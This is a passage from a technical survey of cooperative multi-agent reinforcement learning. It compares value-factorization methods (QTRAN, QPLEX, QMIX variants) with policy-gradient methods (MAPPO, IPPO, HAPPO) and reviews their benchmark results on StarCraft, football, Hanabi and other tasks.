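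In training, QTRAN replaces these conditions with two penalties, one for any mismatch at **ā** and one for when the sum falls below Q_jt at an action the agents tried. The conditions therefore hold only approximately. Rashid and colleagues attribute QTRAN's poor StarCraft results to this difficulty and found it barely better than IQL on fairly easy maps. Amato points out that the proofs, contrary to their reputation, show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every function that does.

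*QPLEX* (2020) builds IGM into the network instead. It works with advantages: A_i is the value of an action minus the value of the agent's best action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the form given in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the team value is

Q_tot = Σ_i Q_i + Σ_i (λ_i − 1) A_i

where each λ_i is positive and may depend on the whole joint action. Writing V_i for agent i's best value, this equals Σ V_i + Σ λ_i A_i. The second sum is 0 when every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise, so IGM always holds. Because the λ_i can vary with the joint action, the other values can be anything below the maximum. In the 8/−12/0 game, set Σ V_i = 8 and give each agent an advantage of −1 for B and C. A weight of 20 then takes the mismatched pairs down to −12, and two weights of 4 take (B, B) down to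 0.

A method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. QPLEX, for example, failed the predator-prey task on which Weighted QMIX succeeded. QPLEX's weights come from an attention mechanism, a network component that calculates how much each input should count, which makes its architecture considerably more complex than QMIX's.

### Dropping the constraint

All these methods keep some safeguard for IGM. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed it from QMIX by letting the mixing weights be negative, and argued that learning tends to reach IGM by itself. They tested this on two one-step games with three actions per agent. Game A is the 8/−12/0 game with the 8 raised to 12. In Game B, (A, A) pays 12, every joint action that includes C pays 10, and the rest pay 0. The agents explored with an ε-greedy policy rather than purely at random. The table gives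 the payoff of the agents' preferred actions after training and the largest error in each method's learned values.

| Method | Game A: payoff | Game A: largest error | Game B: payoff | Game B: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained QMIX | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| QMIX | 0 | 24 | 10 | 11.9 |
| QPLEX | 12 | 44.9 | 12 | 799.9 |
| QTRAN | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Only QMIX's agents chose the wrong joint action. Hu and colleagues count QPLEX among the failures because its values are so far off, but its errors are all at inferior joint actions, and its agents still chose the best one in both games.

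The version that Hu and colleagues tested on larger tasks drops QMIX's monotonicity constraint. Without it, the agents' individual best actions may not maximize Q_tot, so the usual target is unreliable. Hu and colleagues replaced that target with one based on the joint action the agents actually took next, averaged over several lengths of look-ahead. They also added a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This combination beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five training runs each. On two more StarCraft maps, it matched QMIX's final performance but learned more slowly.

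Removing the constraint alone gave very poor results on the hard StarCraft maps, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint helps in most cases. Adding the new target and the bonus reward to ordinary QMIX didn't consistently help either. The benchmark gains therefore come from the changes combined, and they don't show that QMIX is better without its constraint.

### Does learning escape from wrong solutions?

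Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the constraint is unnecessary. They consider a one-step game with payoffs y(**a**) and write **q** for the list of all individual values. The loss is

L(**q**) = Σ_**a** μ(**a** | **q**) ( y(**a**) − Q_tot(**a**; **q**) )²

where μ is the probability that the agents play **a**. They replace the ε-greedy policy with a smooth one, in which a temperature τ sets how strongly the agents favor high values. An unconstrained mixer can fit every payoff exactly, so that L = 0, while the individual values still rank the wrong action first. The theorem holds that such points are unstable. Along a direction that raises the value of the correct action and lowers that of the preferred one, the second derivative of the loss is supposedly about

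−(2/τ) [ y(**u***) − y(**g**) ]

with **u*** the best joint action and **g** the one that the agents prefer. The value is negative, so the point would be a saddle, and learning would slide away from it.

This cannot be right. Probabilities and squares are never negative, so L is never below 0, and any point where L = 0 is a minimum. A smooth function can't curve downward at its minimum. In Game A, suppose the agents prefer a joint action that has a reward of 0 instead of 12, and let τ = 0.1. The formula gives a second derivative of −240. A step of 0.01 in that direction would then change the loss from 0 to ½ × 0.01² × (−240) = −0.012.

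Differentiating the loss directly shows what the curvature is. Each term of the second derivative contains the error y − Q_tot as a factor, except one. The errors are all 0 at a zero-loss point, and what remains, for any direction **v**, is

2 Σ_**a** μ(**a** | **q**) ( **v** · ∇Q_tot(**a**) )²

This expression is never negative and doesn't contain the difference in payoffs. Hu and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for points that satisfy IGM. It applies equally to points that violate IGM, so the loss doesn't steer learning toward either kind. Practical Q-learning ignores the dependence of μ on the values, but this doesn't change the result, because that part of the gradient is also zero when the errors are zero.

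This loss therefore cannot correct a wrong ranking once an unconstrained mixer has fitted every payoff. The runs on Games A and B still reached the right ranking, perhaps because of the path the networks took before the errors disappeared. Hu and colleagues analyze only games with a single state and leave the extension to full Dec-POMDPs for future work.

### Getting stuck on a second-best action

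Tao and colleagues, writing in April 2026, study when the agents' preferred joint action stops changing in methods that do keep IGM. The loss in these methods often depends on the current preferred joint action, for example through the exploration policy or the weights in Weighted QMIX, so the function being minimized changes whenever that action does. They call a joint action a stable point if fitting the values with it as the current preference can lead the agents to prefer it again, and strongly stable if every best fit does so. Training can end at any stable point, so a method that is sure to find the best joint action must make that action the only stable point, and it must be strongly stable.

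The existing methods fall short on this test. In Weighted QMIX, the best action may not be stable. QPLEX can have several stable points that are not optimal, so the outcome depends on where training starts. Earlier proofs did not reveal this because they covered only the case where the agents already prefer the best action. ResQ, a 2022 method, adds a non-positive correction to a monotonic function. Its only stable point is the best action, but the stability is weak, and a team that has found the best action may lose it again.

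Their remedy is to choose actions over several rounds. In the three-action table above, ordinary monotonic fitting leads the agents to (C, C), which has a payoff of 5. The next round replaces each payoff with its gain over 5, or with 0 if there is none. Only (A, A) keeps a positive value, 3, and a monotonic mixer can fit that table exactly, so the agents switch to (A, A). In the following round no action gives a further gain, so the process stops. Assuming that the mixer finds the best possible monotonic fit, Tao and colleagues prove that the lowest-valued actions are never stable when exploration is rare enough, so each round improves on the last until the agents reach the best action.

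The multi-round method was tested in the eight-agent predator-prey task, with penalties of 0, 2 and 5 for a lone capture attempt. Every method did well without a penalty. At a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned to avoid captures altogether and earned about 0, while the multi-round method still did well. On StarCraft, where monotonic methods have less trouble, the multi-round method was among the best in six scenarios and QMIX in three. QTRAN was among the worst in five, QPLEX in three and QMIX in one.

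The comparison with QMIX isn't quite equal, because QMIX agents don't need to communicate after training, while Tao and colleagues describe their method as a form of communication between agents. In each round, an agent's network takes in the joint action the team preferred in the previous round, and a joint value network determines when to stop.

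## MAPPO: policy optimization with a centralized critic

In MAPPO, each agent chooses actions using a policy rather than by comparing values. MAPPO therefore doesn't need QMIX's constraint on values, which ensures that the agents' separate choices form the best joint choice. MAPPO uses its critic only during training, to estimate whether the agents' actions turned out better or worse than expected.

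MAPPO applies proximal policy optimization (PPO) to teams. PPO is a standard single-agent method that limits how far each update moves the policy. MAPPO is on-policy, so it learns from episodes the agents have just played and then discards them. This avoids the problem of stale experience in IQL's replay buffer, but it requires fresh episodes for every round of updates.

### One training iteration

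In the version of Yu and colleagues, with shared networks, an iteration goes as follows:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes. At each step the actor turns an agent's observation and its internal summary of the past into action probabilities, and the agent draws an action from them.
2. The critic takes in global information about each step and outputs a value V, an estimate of the team return from there on.
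3. The algorithm combines the rewards and values into an advantage for each step, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. It also records the return that followed each step.
4. It normalizes the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
5. It goes through the batch several times. Each pass, called an epoch, makes actions with high advantages more likely and moves the critic's values toward the recorded returns.
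6. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policies.

Step 3 uses generalized advantage estimation. The algorithm first computes the surprise at each step, the difference between what the critic predicted and what it predicts one step later:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

It then works backward from the end of the episode, where A′ is the advantage at the following step:

A = δ + γλ A′

Suppose a three-step episode ends in a delivery worth 1, with no reward before that, and the critic's values at the three steps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the surprises are 0.094, 0.192 and 0.2. The last action has an advantage of 0.2, the second 0.192 + 0.9405 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the first 0.094 + 0.9405 × 0.38 = 0.45.

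The parameter λ sets how much the advantage estimate depends on the critic. With λ = 0, the first action's advantage would be 0.094, which is only as accurate as the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ = 1, it would be 0.48, the actual discounted return of 0.98 minus the predicted 0.5. That figure doesn't depend on the critic's later estimates, but it is affected by all the randomness in the rest of the episode.

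If the critic has the same input for every agent, all agents have the same advantage at each step. When one robot delivers a shelf while another stands idle, both robots' actions become more likely. This averages out over many episodes because the idle robot's choices have no consistent relation to the result, but it adds noise. Amato describes an earlier method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), that tries to separate each agent's contribution. It subtracts the value the team could expect if one agent redrew its action from its policy while the others kept their actions. Newer methods, including MAPPO, tend to outperform COMA.

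Developers discard the critic after training, so centralizing it can improve a team only by improving the updates.

### The clipped objective

Step 5 reuses the same episodes several times, although the policy changes with every update. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The actor maximizes the average over all agents and steps of

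min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With a clip range ε of 0.2, a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 2, the first term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the smaller, 2.4. Raising the ratio further wouldn't change this number, so this sample no longer pushes the action's probability up. If the action had a probability of 0.30 when the agent took it, the push stops at 0.36.

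For a bad action, the limit applies to decreases in the ratio. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 0.5, the terms are −1.0 and −1.6, and the objective takes −1.6, which again doesn't change with the ratio. But if the ratio has risen to 1.5, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and the objective takes −3.0. This term does change with the ratio, so the update can still undo a mistaken increase. Clipping doesn't strictly limit the change in the policy, because updates from other samples alter the same weights.

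Yu and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy, to keep the agents exploring. They also clip the critic's updates. For each step, they compute the squared error of the new value and of the new value limited to within ε of the old one, and use the larger error as the loss. Suppose the old value was 3, the return was 5, the new value is 4 and ε is 0.2. The limited value is 3.2, and its squared error of 3.24 exceeds the new value's error of 1. Small changes in the new value then don't affect the loss, so this sample stops changing the critic.

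### Independent PPO

Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same updates, but its critic receives only the agent's local information. Its advantages therefore differ between agents, even though all agents receive the same reward. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested a version in which all agents share one actor and one critic. As with IQL, sharing makes this version a form of CTDE in Amato's classification.

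Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested why IPPO succeeds where other independent methods struggle, using the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit. Without any clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they examined. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped only on some maps. Lowering the learning rate without clipping did not produce the same gain, so clipping does more than slow learning. They suggest that it suppresses the destructive updates that changing teammates can cause.

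### Five settings that affect performance

Researchers had long thought PPO needed too much data for multi-agent tasks. Yu and colleagues found it competitive with methods such as QMIX when trained on similar amounts of experience, and attributed much of its performance to five design choices. They tested each choice with MAPPO, mostly on SMAC and simple two-dimensional particle tasks.

MAPPO uses **value normalization** because the critic's targets change greatly as a team improves. In Spread, a particle task in which agents must cover landmarks, returns range from below −200 to 0. MAPPO keeps a running average and standard deviation of the targets, trains the critic on normalized targets, and converts the critic's outputs back before computing advantages. Normalization was critical in Spread. On several SMAC maps it raised the final win rate or made training runs more consistent, and it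 never hurt performance.

**Critic inputs.** A critic can have global information in several forms, and Yu and colleagues compared four on SMAC:

| Input | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | Every agent's local observation, joined end to end | Ineffective, especially with many agents |
| Environment-provided state | General information such as the health and position of all units | Better, but weak on harder maps |
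| Agent-specific state | The environment-provided state plus one agent's own observation | Strong |
| Feature-pruned state | The agent-specific state without the repeated features | Strong, and better than the unpruned version on a few maps |

Concatenated observations grow with team size and omit anything no agent can observe. The environment-provided state in SMAC omits details that matter to a single unit, such as which actions it can take and how far away its enemies are. The agent-specific state combines the environment-provided state with these details, but it repeats some features and so is larger than necessary. Pruning removes the duplicates but requires knowing which features overlap.

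**Epochs and minibatches.** In single-agent control tasks, practitioners commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 minibatches and train for tens of epochs. MAPPO did worse with this much reuse. On SMAC, 15 epochs consistently led to worse policies, while 5 or 10 worked well. On the two easiest particle tasks, 15 epochs reached the same final result sooner. With four minibatches, MAPPO failed on all the selected SMAC maps, and undivided batches gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. Larger minibatches give more accurate gradients. Yu and colleagues suspect that fewer epochs help because each agent's teammates then change less in one iteration. The clipped objective fits this explanation because its ratio ρ corrects only for the change in an agent's own policy.

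**Clipping range.** With ε = 0.05, MAPPO learned more slowly on several maps, but its final win rates were high and varied little between runs. Values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often gave worse results, although 0.2 is common in single-agent work. Yu and colleagues again suggest that smaller policy changes help by making the environment more stable for the other agents, and they recommend keeping ε below 0.2.

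**Batch size.** On SMAC and in a football simulator, MAPPO performed poorly below a certain batch size. Above it, more data per update often didn't help and could make learning less efficient, because the agents had to play more episodes between updates.

These recommendations come from tasks with discrete actions and, almost always, identical agents, so they are less certain to hold for teams whose members differ.

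### When a centralized critic helps

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under idealized conditions, centralized and local critics give the same policy gradient on average. Many researchers had assumed that a critic with more information would make agents cooperate better. A local critic scores one agent's action given its own history, while a centralized critic scores the joint action given all histories. Once both have learned the correct values, the local value is the average of the joint values over what the teammates might have seen and done, so the expected gradients are equal. The gradient from the centralized critic varies at least as much from sample to sample, because that averaging happens during the policy updates instead of inside the critic.

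In their example game, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other combinations give 0. If the agents choose at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a centralized critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The centralized critic's values have the same average, but they make the policy updates noisier.

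A centralized critic also doesn't prevent the failure seen with IQL in the climbing game. The critic quickly learns that the best joint action has a reward of 11, but the update for one agent's part in it still depends on what the other agent does. When their teammates act randomly, the agents therefore learn to avoid that action, as IQL agents do. In 50 runs, centralized and decentralized critics both led the agents to a joint action with a reward of 5, while a single controller choosing both actions found the best one.

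The result about variance doesn't carry over directly to MAPPO, because its critic doesn't take actions as input. In the breakfast game with random play, the critics of MAPPO and IPPO would both output the average payoff, 1, so their advantages would be identical. The two differ when the state contains something relevant that an agent cannot observe, and global information can then remove noise as well as add it. Suppose half of all battles have hidden enemy reinforcements, and the return is 0 with them and 10 without them, whatever the agents do. A local critic predicts 5 every time, so the advantages are +5 or −5, and training makes the agents' actions more or less likely even though they didn't affect the return. A critic whose input includes the reinforcements predicts 0 or 10, so the advantages are 0.

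Lyu and colleagues compared centralized and local critics that score actions and found that they performed about the same in most tasks, including SMAC. The centralized critic was less reliable in several navigation tasks. It also fell behind in a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12 and each agent's possible observations multiplied. They describe the choice as a trade-off in which a centralized critic's estimates should be less biased, because it copes better with changing teammates, but its policy updates are more variable. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that both kinds struggle with larger teams, because the number of joint histories and actions grows exponentially for a centralized critic, while a local critic has to learn from increasingly noisy targets.

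#### StarCraft results that changed with the implementation

Early SMAC results seemed to favor IPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared it with another group's MAPPO results and with their own version that used a centralized critic, which did substantially worse than IPPO on a selection of hard maps. The table compares their median win rates, in percent, with those that Yu and colleagues later reported on the same maps. The "pruned" column shows MAPPO with the feature-pruned input.

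| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt | MAPPO, Schroeder de Witt | IPPO, Yu | MAPPO pruned, Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

MAPPO's failure on corridor evidently came from the implementation, not from centralization. The critic's input likely contributed. The earlier MAPPO gave its critic the full state without the agent's own observation, and Yu and colleagues found that this kind of input works poorly on harder maps. With better inputs, MAPPO and IPPO were nearly equal on most maps. On a map with 27 agents, however, MAPPO with a pruned critic input won 93.8% of battles and IPPO won 69.5%.

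Amato gives another reason not to rely on the state alone. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure, and they can listen for noisy hints before opening one. After ten hints that the tiger is on the left, the agents can expect a much higher reward than at the start. A critic that receives only the state has just two values, one for each position of the tiger, so it cannot represent this improvement and gives no credit for listening. A critic that receives both the history and the state avoids this bias. State-only critics can still work on SMAC because its battles are close to fully observable.

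#### Results from 2026

Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, built a battle simulator in which they could vary how much an agent needs to know beyond its own field of view. In three scenarios where local observations were sufficient, IPPO beat MAPPO. In two others, clover and ribbon, the agents start with separate fields of view and cannot observe all the enemies. Lee and colleagues compared each critic's values with the returns that the current policy achieved over many simulated battles. The centralized critic was considerably more accurate in clover and ribbon but had little or no advantage where local information was enough. Across their runs, larger value errors were correlated with lower returns (−0.82), though this does not establish that the errors caused the lower returns.

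The card game Hanabi fits the same pattern. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and MAPPO's critic also receives the hidden cards as input. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MAPPO averaged 23.89 with two players and 23.04 with five, while IPPO averaged 24.00 and 20.75.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) is a broader comparison, and its results favor the centralized critic more often than the StarCraft results do. It covers 32 scenarios in which the two methods differ, with 10 runs each, separate settings for every scenario and no parameter sharing. The median difference favored MAPPO in 29 scenarios, all except two-player Hanabi, one cooking task and one battle. Several gaps were tiny, but some were large, notably in simulated robots where each agent controls part of a body. Yu and colleagues mostly used shared networks, so each local critic could learn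 from every agent's experience. That may explain part of the contrast, although the tasks and settings also differed.

Giving the critic more information doesn't give the agents an ability they have failed to discover. In a task from *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), only one agent knows a hidden variable and must learn to communicate it to its partner. IPPO's learned communication scored 0.562 and MAPPO's scored 0.531, both far below a hand-designed signal. The critic evaluates the messages the agents try but doesn't search for better ones.

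A centralized critic may still lack some information. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where a network of centers learns to redistribute supplies, the critic receives all centers' observations and the shipments in transit, but not the simulator's hidden variables, such as how severe an episode will be. Such a critic can pool the team's information, but the remaining uncertainty is still a source of noise.

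### Updating one agent at a time: HAPPO and HATRPO

Single-agent PPO approximates a procedure whose updates provably never make the policy worse. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that MAPPO loses this property when agents with separate policies update at the same time. Each agent's change may improve the team's performance if the other agents stay as they are, but the changes together may make it worse.

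They illustrate this with two agents that each choose a number and receive the product as the shared reward. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of −0.25 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2. The expected reward is the product of the means, −0.0625. Agent 1 does better by raising its mean because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 does better by lowering its mean because agent 1's is negative. The example's limit on policy changes lets each mean move by up to 1. If both agents move at once, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, the expected reward rises to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. Agent 2 then does better by raising its mean, because agent 1's is now positive. Raising it to 1.25 increases the expected reward to 0.94.

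Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) and heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimization (HATRPO) use this second approach. Both rely on the fact that a team's joint advantage is the sum of its agents' individual advantages, if each agent's advantage is calculated given the choices of the agents before it. In the breakfast game with random play, the average payoff is 1. Choosing cereal raises the expected payoff to 1.5, a gain of 0.5. Given cereal, choosing milk raises it to 3, a gain of 1.5. The gains add up to 2, the joint advantage of cereal with milk. Unlike QMIX's mixing, this decomposition needs no assumption about the shape of the team value.

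In each iteration, HAPPO puts the agents in a random order and updates them in turn on the same batch. Agent 1 uses the ordinary clipped objective. For every later agent, the algorithm replaces the advantage A with

M = A × (product of the ratios ρ of all agents already updated)

Suppose A is 2. If the first agent's update made its action more likely, with a ratio of 1.2, the second agent learns from M = 2.4. If the ratio was 0.8, M is 1.6. Experience that fits the teammates' new policies therefore counts for more. This corrects for changes in teammates' policies, which MAPPO's ratio does not, and it requires no new episodes. HATRPO uses the same sequential updates but replaces clipping with an explicit limit on how far the policy may move on average, which takes more computation.

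The guarantee comes from an idealized version in which each agent maximizes its expected advantage, given the updates other agents have already made, minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always score 0 by keeping its policy, so its best score is never negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team return rises by at least the sum of these best scores, so it can never fall. If every update order has a fixed, nonzero chance of occurring, the policies also approach a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone.

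Amato stresses that these results hold only if the agents can observe the full state, and that the equilibrium may be a bad one, such as (B, B) in the 8/−12/0 game, where Q-learning agents that take turns can also get stuck.

The practical algorithms also replace the exact penalty with approximations. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) closes part of this gap between theory and practice by showing that the objectives of HAPPO and HATRPO belong to a wider family with the same two guarantees. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends that framework. The theory still assumes correct advantages, which a learned critic can only estimate.

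Kuba and colleagues found that HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate on three SMAC maps. On simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, HAPPO and HATRPO beat MAPPO and IPPO in every scenario, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO in almost all tasks. But in this comparison agents shared parameters under MAPPO and IPPO and not under HAPPO and HATRPO, so the gains may come partly from letting each body part have its own policy. Kuba and colleagues argue that sharing parameters can worsen results when agents need to behave differently.

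## Benchmarks and the scores the three methods reach

Researchers rank QMIX, MAPPO and IQL by the team return or win rate that trained agents reach in simulated tasks. Six sets of tasks recur in these comparisons, and they differ in how much each agent observes and how often the team receives a reward. The ranking of the three methods changes from one set to another.

### What agents see, do and earn

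*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, the best-known benchmark set, built from the video game StarCraft II. SMAC keeps the game's battles but leaves out its economy. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's hand-written rules control the enemy.

An agent observes a circle of radius 9 around its unit. For each living unit inside the circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type, plus the last action if the unit is a teammate. It also senses the height of the surrounding ground and whether units can walk there. It cannot tell a teammate outside the circle from a dead one.

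Agents can move, stop or attack a chosen enemy within a range of 6. They see farther than they can shoot, so they must learn to approach before firing. Each enemy adds an attack action, so the number of actions ranges from 7 to 70 depending on the map. Good play includes concentrating fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a unit that is about to die, and kiting, which means retreating so that the enemy gives chase and does little damage.

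The team earns reward for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, which counts as a loss. The usual score is the win rate, which doesn't always match the return because a losing team may still do a lot of damage. Most map names list the units on each side. For example, six Hydralisks fight eight Zealots in 6h vs 8z, and 27 Marines fight 30 in 27m vs 30m.

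The particle environments are small two-dimensional worlds in which agents move among landmarks. In most of them, every agent observes everything relevant. In Spread, the agents must together cover all the landmarks. In Speaker-Listener, one agent sends instructions and the other must follow them to the right landmark. In Tag, the team chases a prey that follows a fixed policy. One badly placed agent can sharply lower the team's reward.

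Google Research Football is a football simulator. Comparisons often use its short drills, such as a counterattack or a corner, in which the agents try to score against scripted opponents. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, each agent observed the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO were the same algorithm. The agents shared a frequent reward, the sum of their individual rewards, and the score was the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

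In the card game Hanabi, two to five players take turns and earn points by stacking cards in ascending order, up to a maximum of 25. Because players cannot see their own cards, they have to spend tokens on hints and work out what their teammates' hints and plays imply.

The other two sets, which Papoudakis and colleagues released as software, have rarer rewards. In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and try to load food items next to them. Each agent and each item has a level, and agents can load an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Agents of levels 1 and 2 can therefore load a level-3 item together but not alone. Some versions limit how far agents see or require the whole team for every item. The highest possible return is 1.

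In the robotic warehouse benchmark, robots observe a 3-by-3 patch of floor and earn reward only for delivering requested shelves. They must also carry each shelf back afterward, and robots in larger teams can get stuck in the narrow passages.

### From QMIX's lead to MAPPO's

Rashid and colleagues (2020) found that QMIX beat IQL, VDN and COMA on SMAC in both final performance and learning speed. It led considerably on the harder maps and with teams of mixed unit types. Members of the same group had built SMAC and the PyMARL software, and QMIX became a standard baseline for work on SMAC.

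Papoudakis and colleagues ran a broader test of nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Methods that learn only from fresh episodes, such as MAPPO and IPPO, trained for ten times as many steps as methods with a replay buffer, such as QMIX and IQL. On SMAC and the warehouse tasks, this was 40 million steps against 4 million. The table shows returns on some of the tasks with shared networks. Each method was evaluated 41 times during training, and each figure is its highest average return over five runs at any one evaluation.

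| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles: Speaker-Listener | −18.4 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −11.6 |
| Particles: Tag | 22.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| SMAC: MMM2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| SMAC: 3s vs 5z | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| Foraging: 8×8 grid, 2 agents, short sight | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Foraging: 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
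| Warehouse: tiny, 4 robots | 0.7 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.3 |

QMIX had a higher mean than IQL on eight of the nine particle and SMAC tasks. IQL was ahead on four of the seven foraging tasks and tied on one, so mixing the agents' values gave no clear benefit there. Excluding two simple payoff games, MAPPO had a higher mean than QMIX on 14 of 19 tasks, although several of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

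The warehouse results have two possible causes. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that when deliveries are rare, an agent's individual value is rarely above 0, which leaves QMIX with little to divide among the agents. QMIX also had a tenth of MAPPO's experience, so it had far fewer chances to encounter a delivery. All four replay-based methods failed in the warehouse. COMA also failed despite its larger experience budget, so experience alone was not enough.

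None of the three methods stood out in the payoff games. Agents played the climbing game 25 times in a row. Independent learners tend to avoid its best joint action, which would have earned 275 if chosen every time. MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX averaged 175, equal to earning the safer payoff of 7 on every play, and IQL averaged 195. In a second game, with penalties of 25 or more for a mismatch, all nine methods tested earned about 50 out of a possible 250.

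#### Yu and colleagues' comparison

Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO and QMIX for the same number of steps on SMAC, up to 10 million, and searched the same number of settings for each. They did six training runs per map and took the median of the last ten win rates in each run. The table shows the median of these values across runs, in percent, for seven of the harder maps. The MAPPO results use the feature-pruned critic input.

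| Map | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 10m vs 11m | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 5m vs 6m | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| 27m vs 30m | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| 6h vs 8z | 88.3 | 9.4 |

QMIX was within nine points of MAPPO on 18 of the 23 maps and never ahead, so MAPPO's lead comes mostly from a few maps. The largest gap was on 6h vs 8z. The centralized critic cannot explain it, because IPPO, which has none, did nearly as well as MAPPO on that map. Learning from a replay buffer doesn't explain it either, because RODE, a later replay-based method, won 78.1% of games there and 96.8% on 27m vs 30m, according to its own developers' results.

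The gap was wider in football. The table gives success rates in percent, including those of CDS, a replay-based method that adds its own bonus reward to the game's reward.

| Drill | MAPPO | QMIX | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| Counterattack, easy | 88 | 16 | 63 |
| Counterattack, hard | 77 | 3 | 58 |
| Corner | 66 | 16 | 4 |
| Pass and shoot | 95 | 8 | 94 |
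| Run, pass and shoot | 77 | 8 | 62 |

Since every player saw the full state, MAPPO's critic had no more information than the players did. CDS did far better than QMIX on five of the six drills with the same number of steps, so QMIX may have had trouble scoring goals to learn from. But CDS also differs from QMIX in other ways, and it did worse on corners.

On three particle tasks, MAPPO and QMIX performed about equally. The Hanabi comparison included VDN, which adds the agents' values, but not QMIX or IQL. With two players, VDN averaged 23.83 points, about the same as MAPPO. With five players, its average fell to 21.28, nearly two points behind MAPPO. Hanabi takes far more experience to learn than the other tasks, and these methods trained for up to 10 billion steps.

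### Why the ranking changes between studies

Part of the difference comes from tuning. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each method on one task per set and reused the settings on the rest, which favors methods that work well with the same settings across tasks. Yu and colleagues searched equally many settings for MAPPO and QMIX, but such a search can still tune one method better than the other, depending on which settings the researchers vary. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) examined methods presented as improvements on QMIX and traced much of the improvement to code changes that had little to do with the methods' central ideas. With similar changes, QMIX outperformed those methods on SMAC.

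The choice of maps also affects how the methods compare. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-analysis of published results on six of SMAC's 14 maps, in which QMIX lost its lead over VDN. By 2021, published methods were already winning nearly every battle on most of the widely used maps, so a few difficult maps decide most comparisons.

The ranking of the methods can also depend on how many steps they train for. Yu and colleagues reported MAPPO's results at the smaller number of steps that RODE's developers had used. With this shorter training, MAPPO won 51.6% of battles on MMM2, compared with 90.6% after the longer training, and 65.6% on 5m vs 6m, compared with 89.1%. QMIX can reuse old episodes, so shorter training should lower its win rate less.

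Parallel simulators have weakened that advantage. The simulator of Hawili and colleagues runs 1,024 games at once on a single graphics card, at about 50,000 game steps per second. When new episodes can be generated this quickly, it matters little that MAPPO discards them, and the limit becomes computing time. Training for 250 million steps took the PPO methods 3.6 to 4.3 hours and QMIX 5.5 hours.

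Differences in global inputs are another source of disagreement, as MAPPO's conflicting results on corridor showed. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic a state tailored to each agent, while QMIX's mixing network received only the general state and got each agent's details through the individual values. They also tried other mixer inputs while tuning QMIX, so this difference probably accounts for only part of MAPPO's lead.

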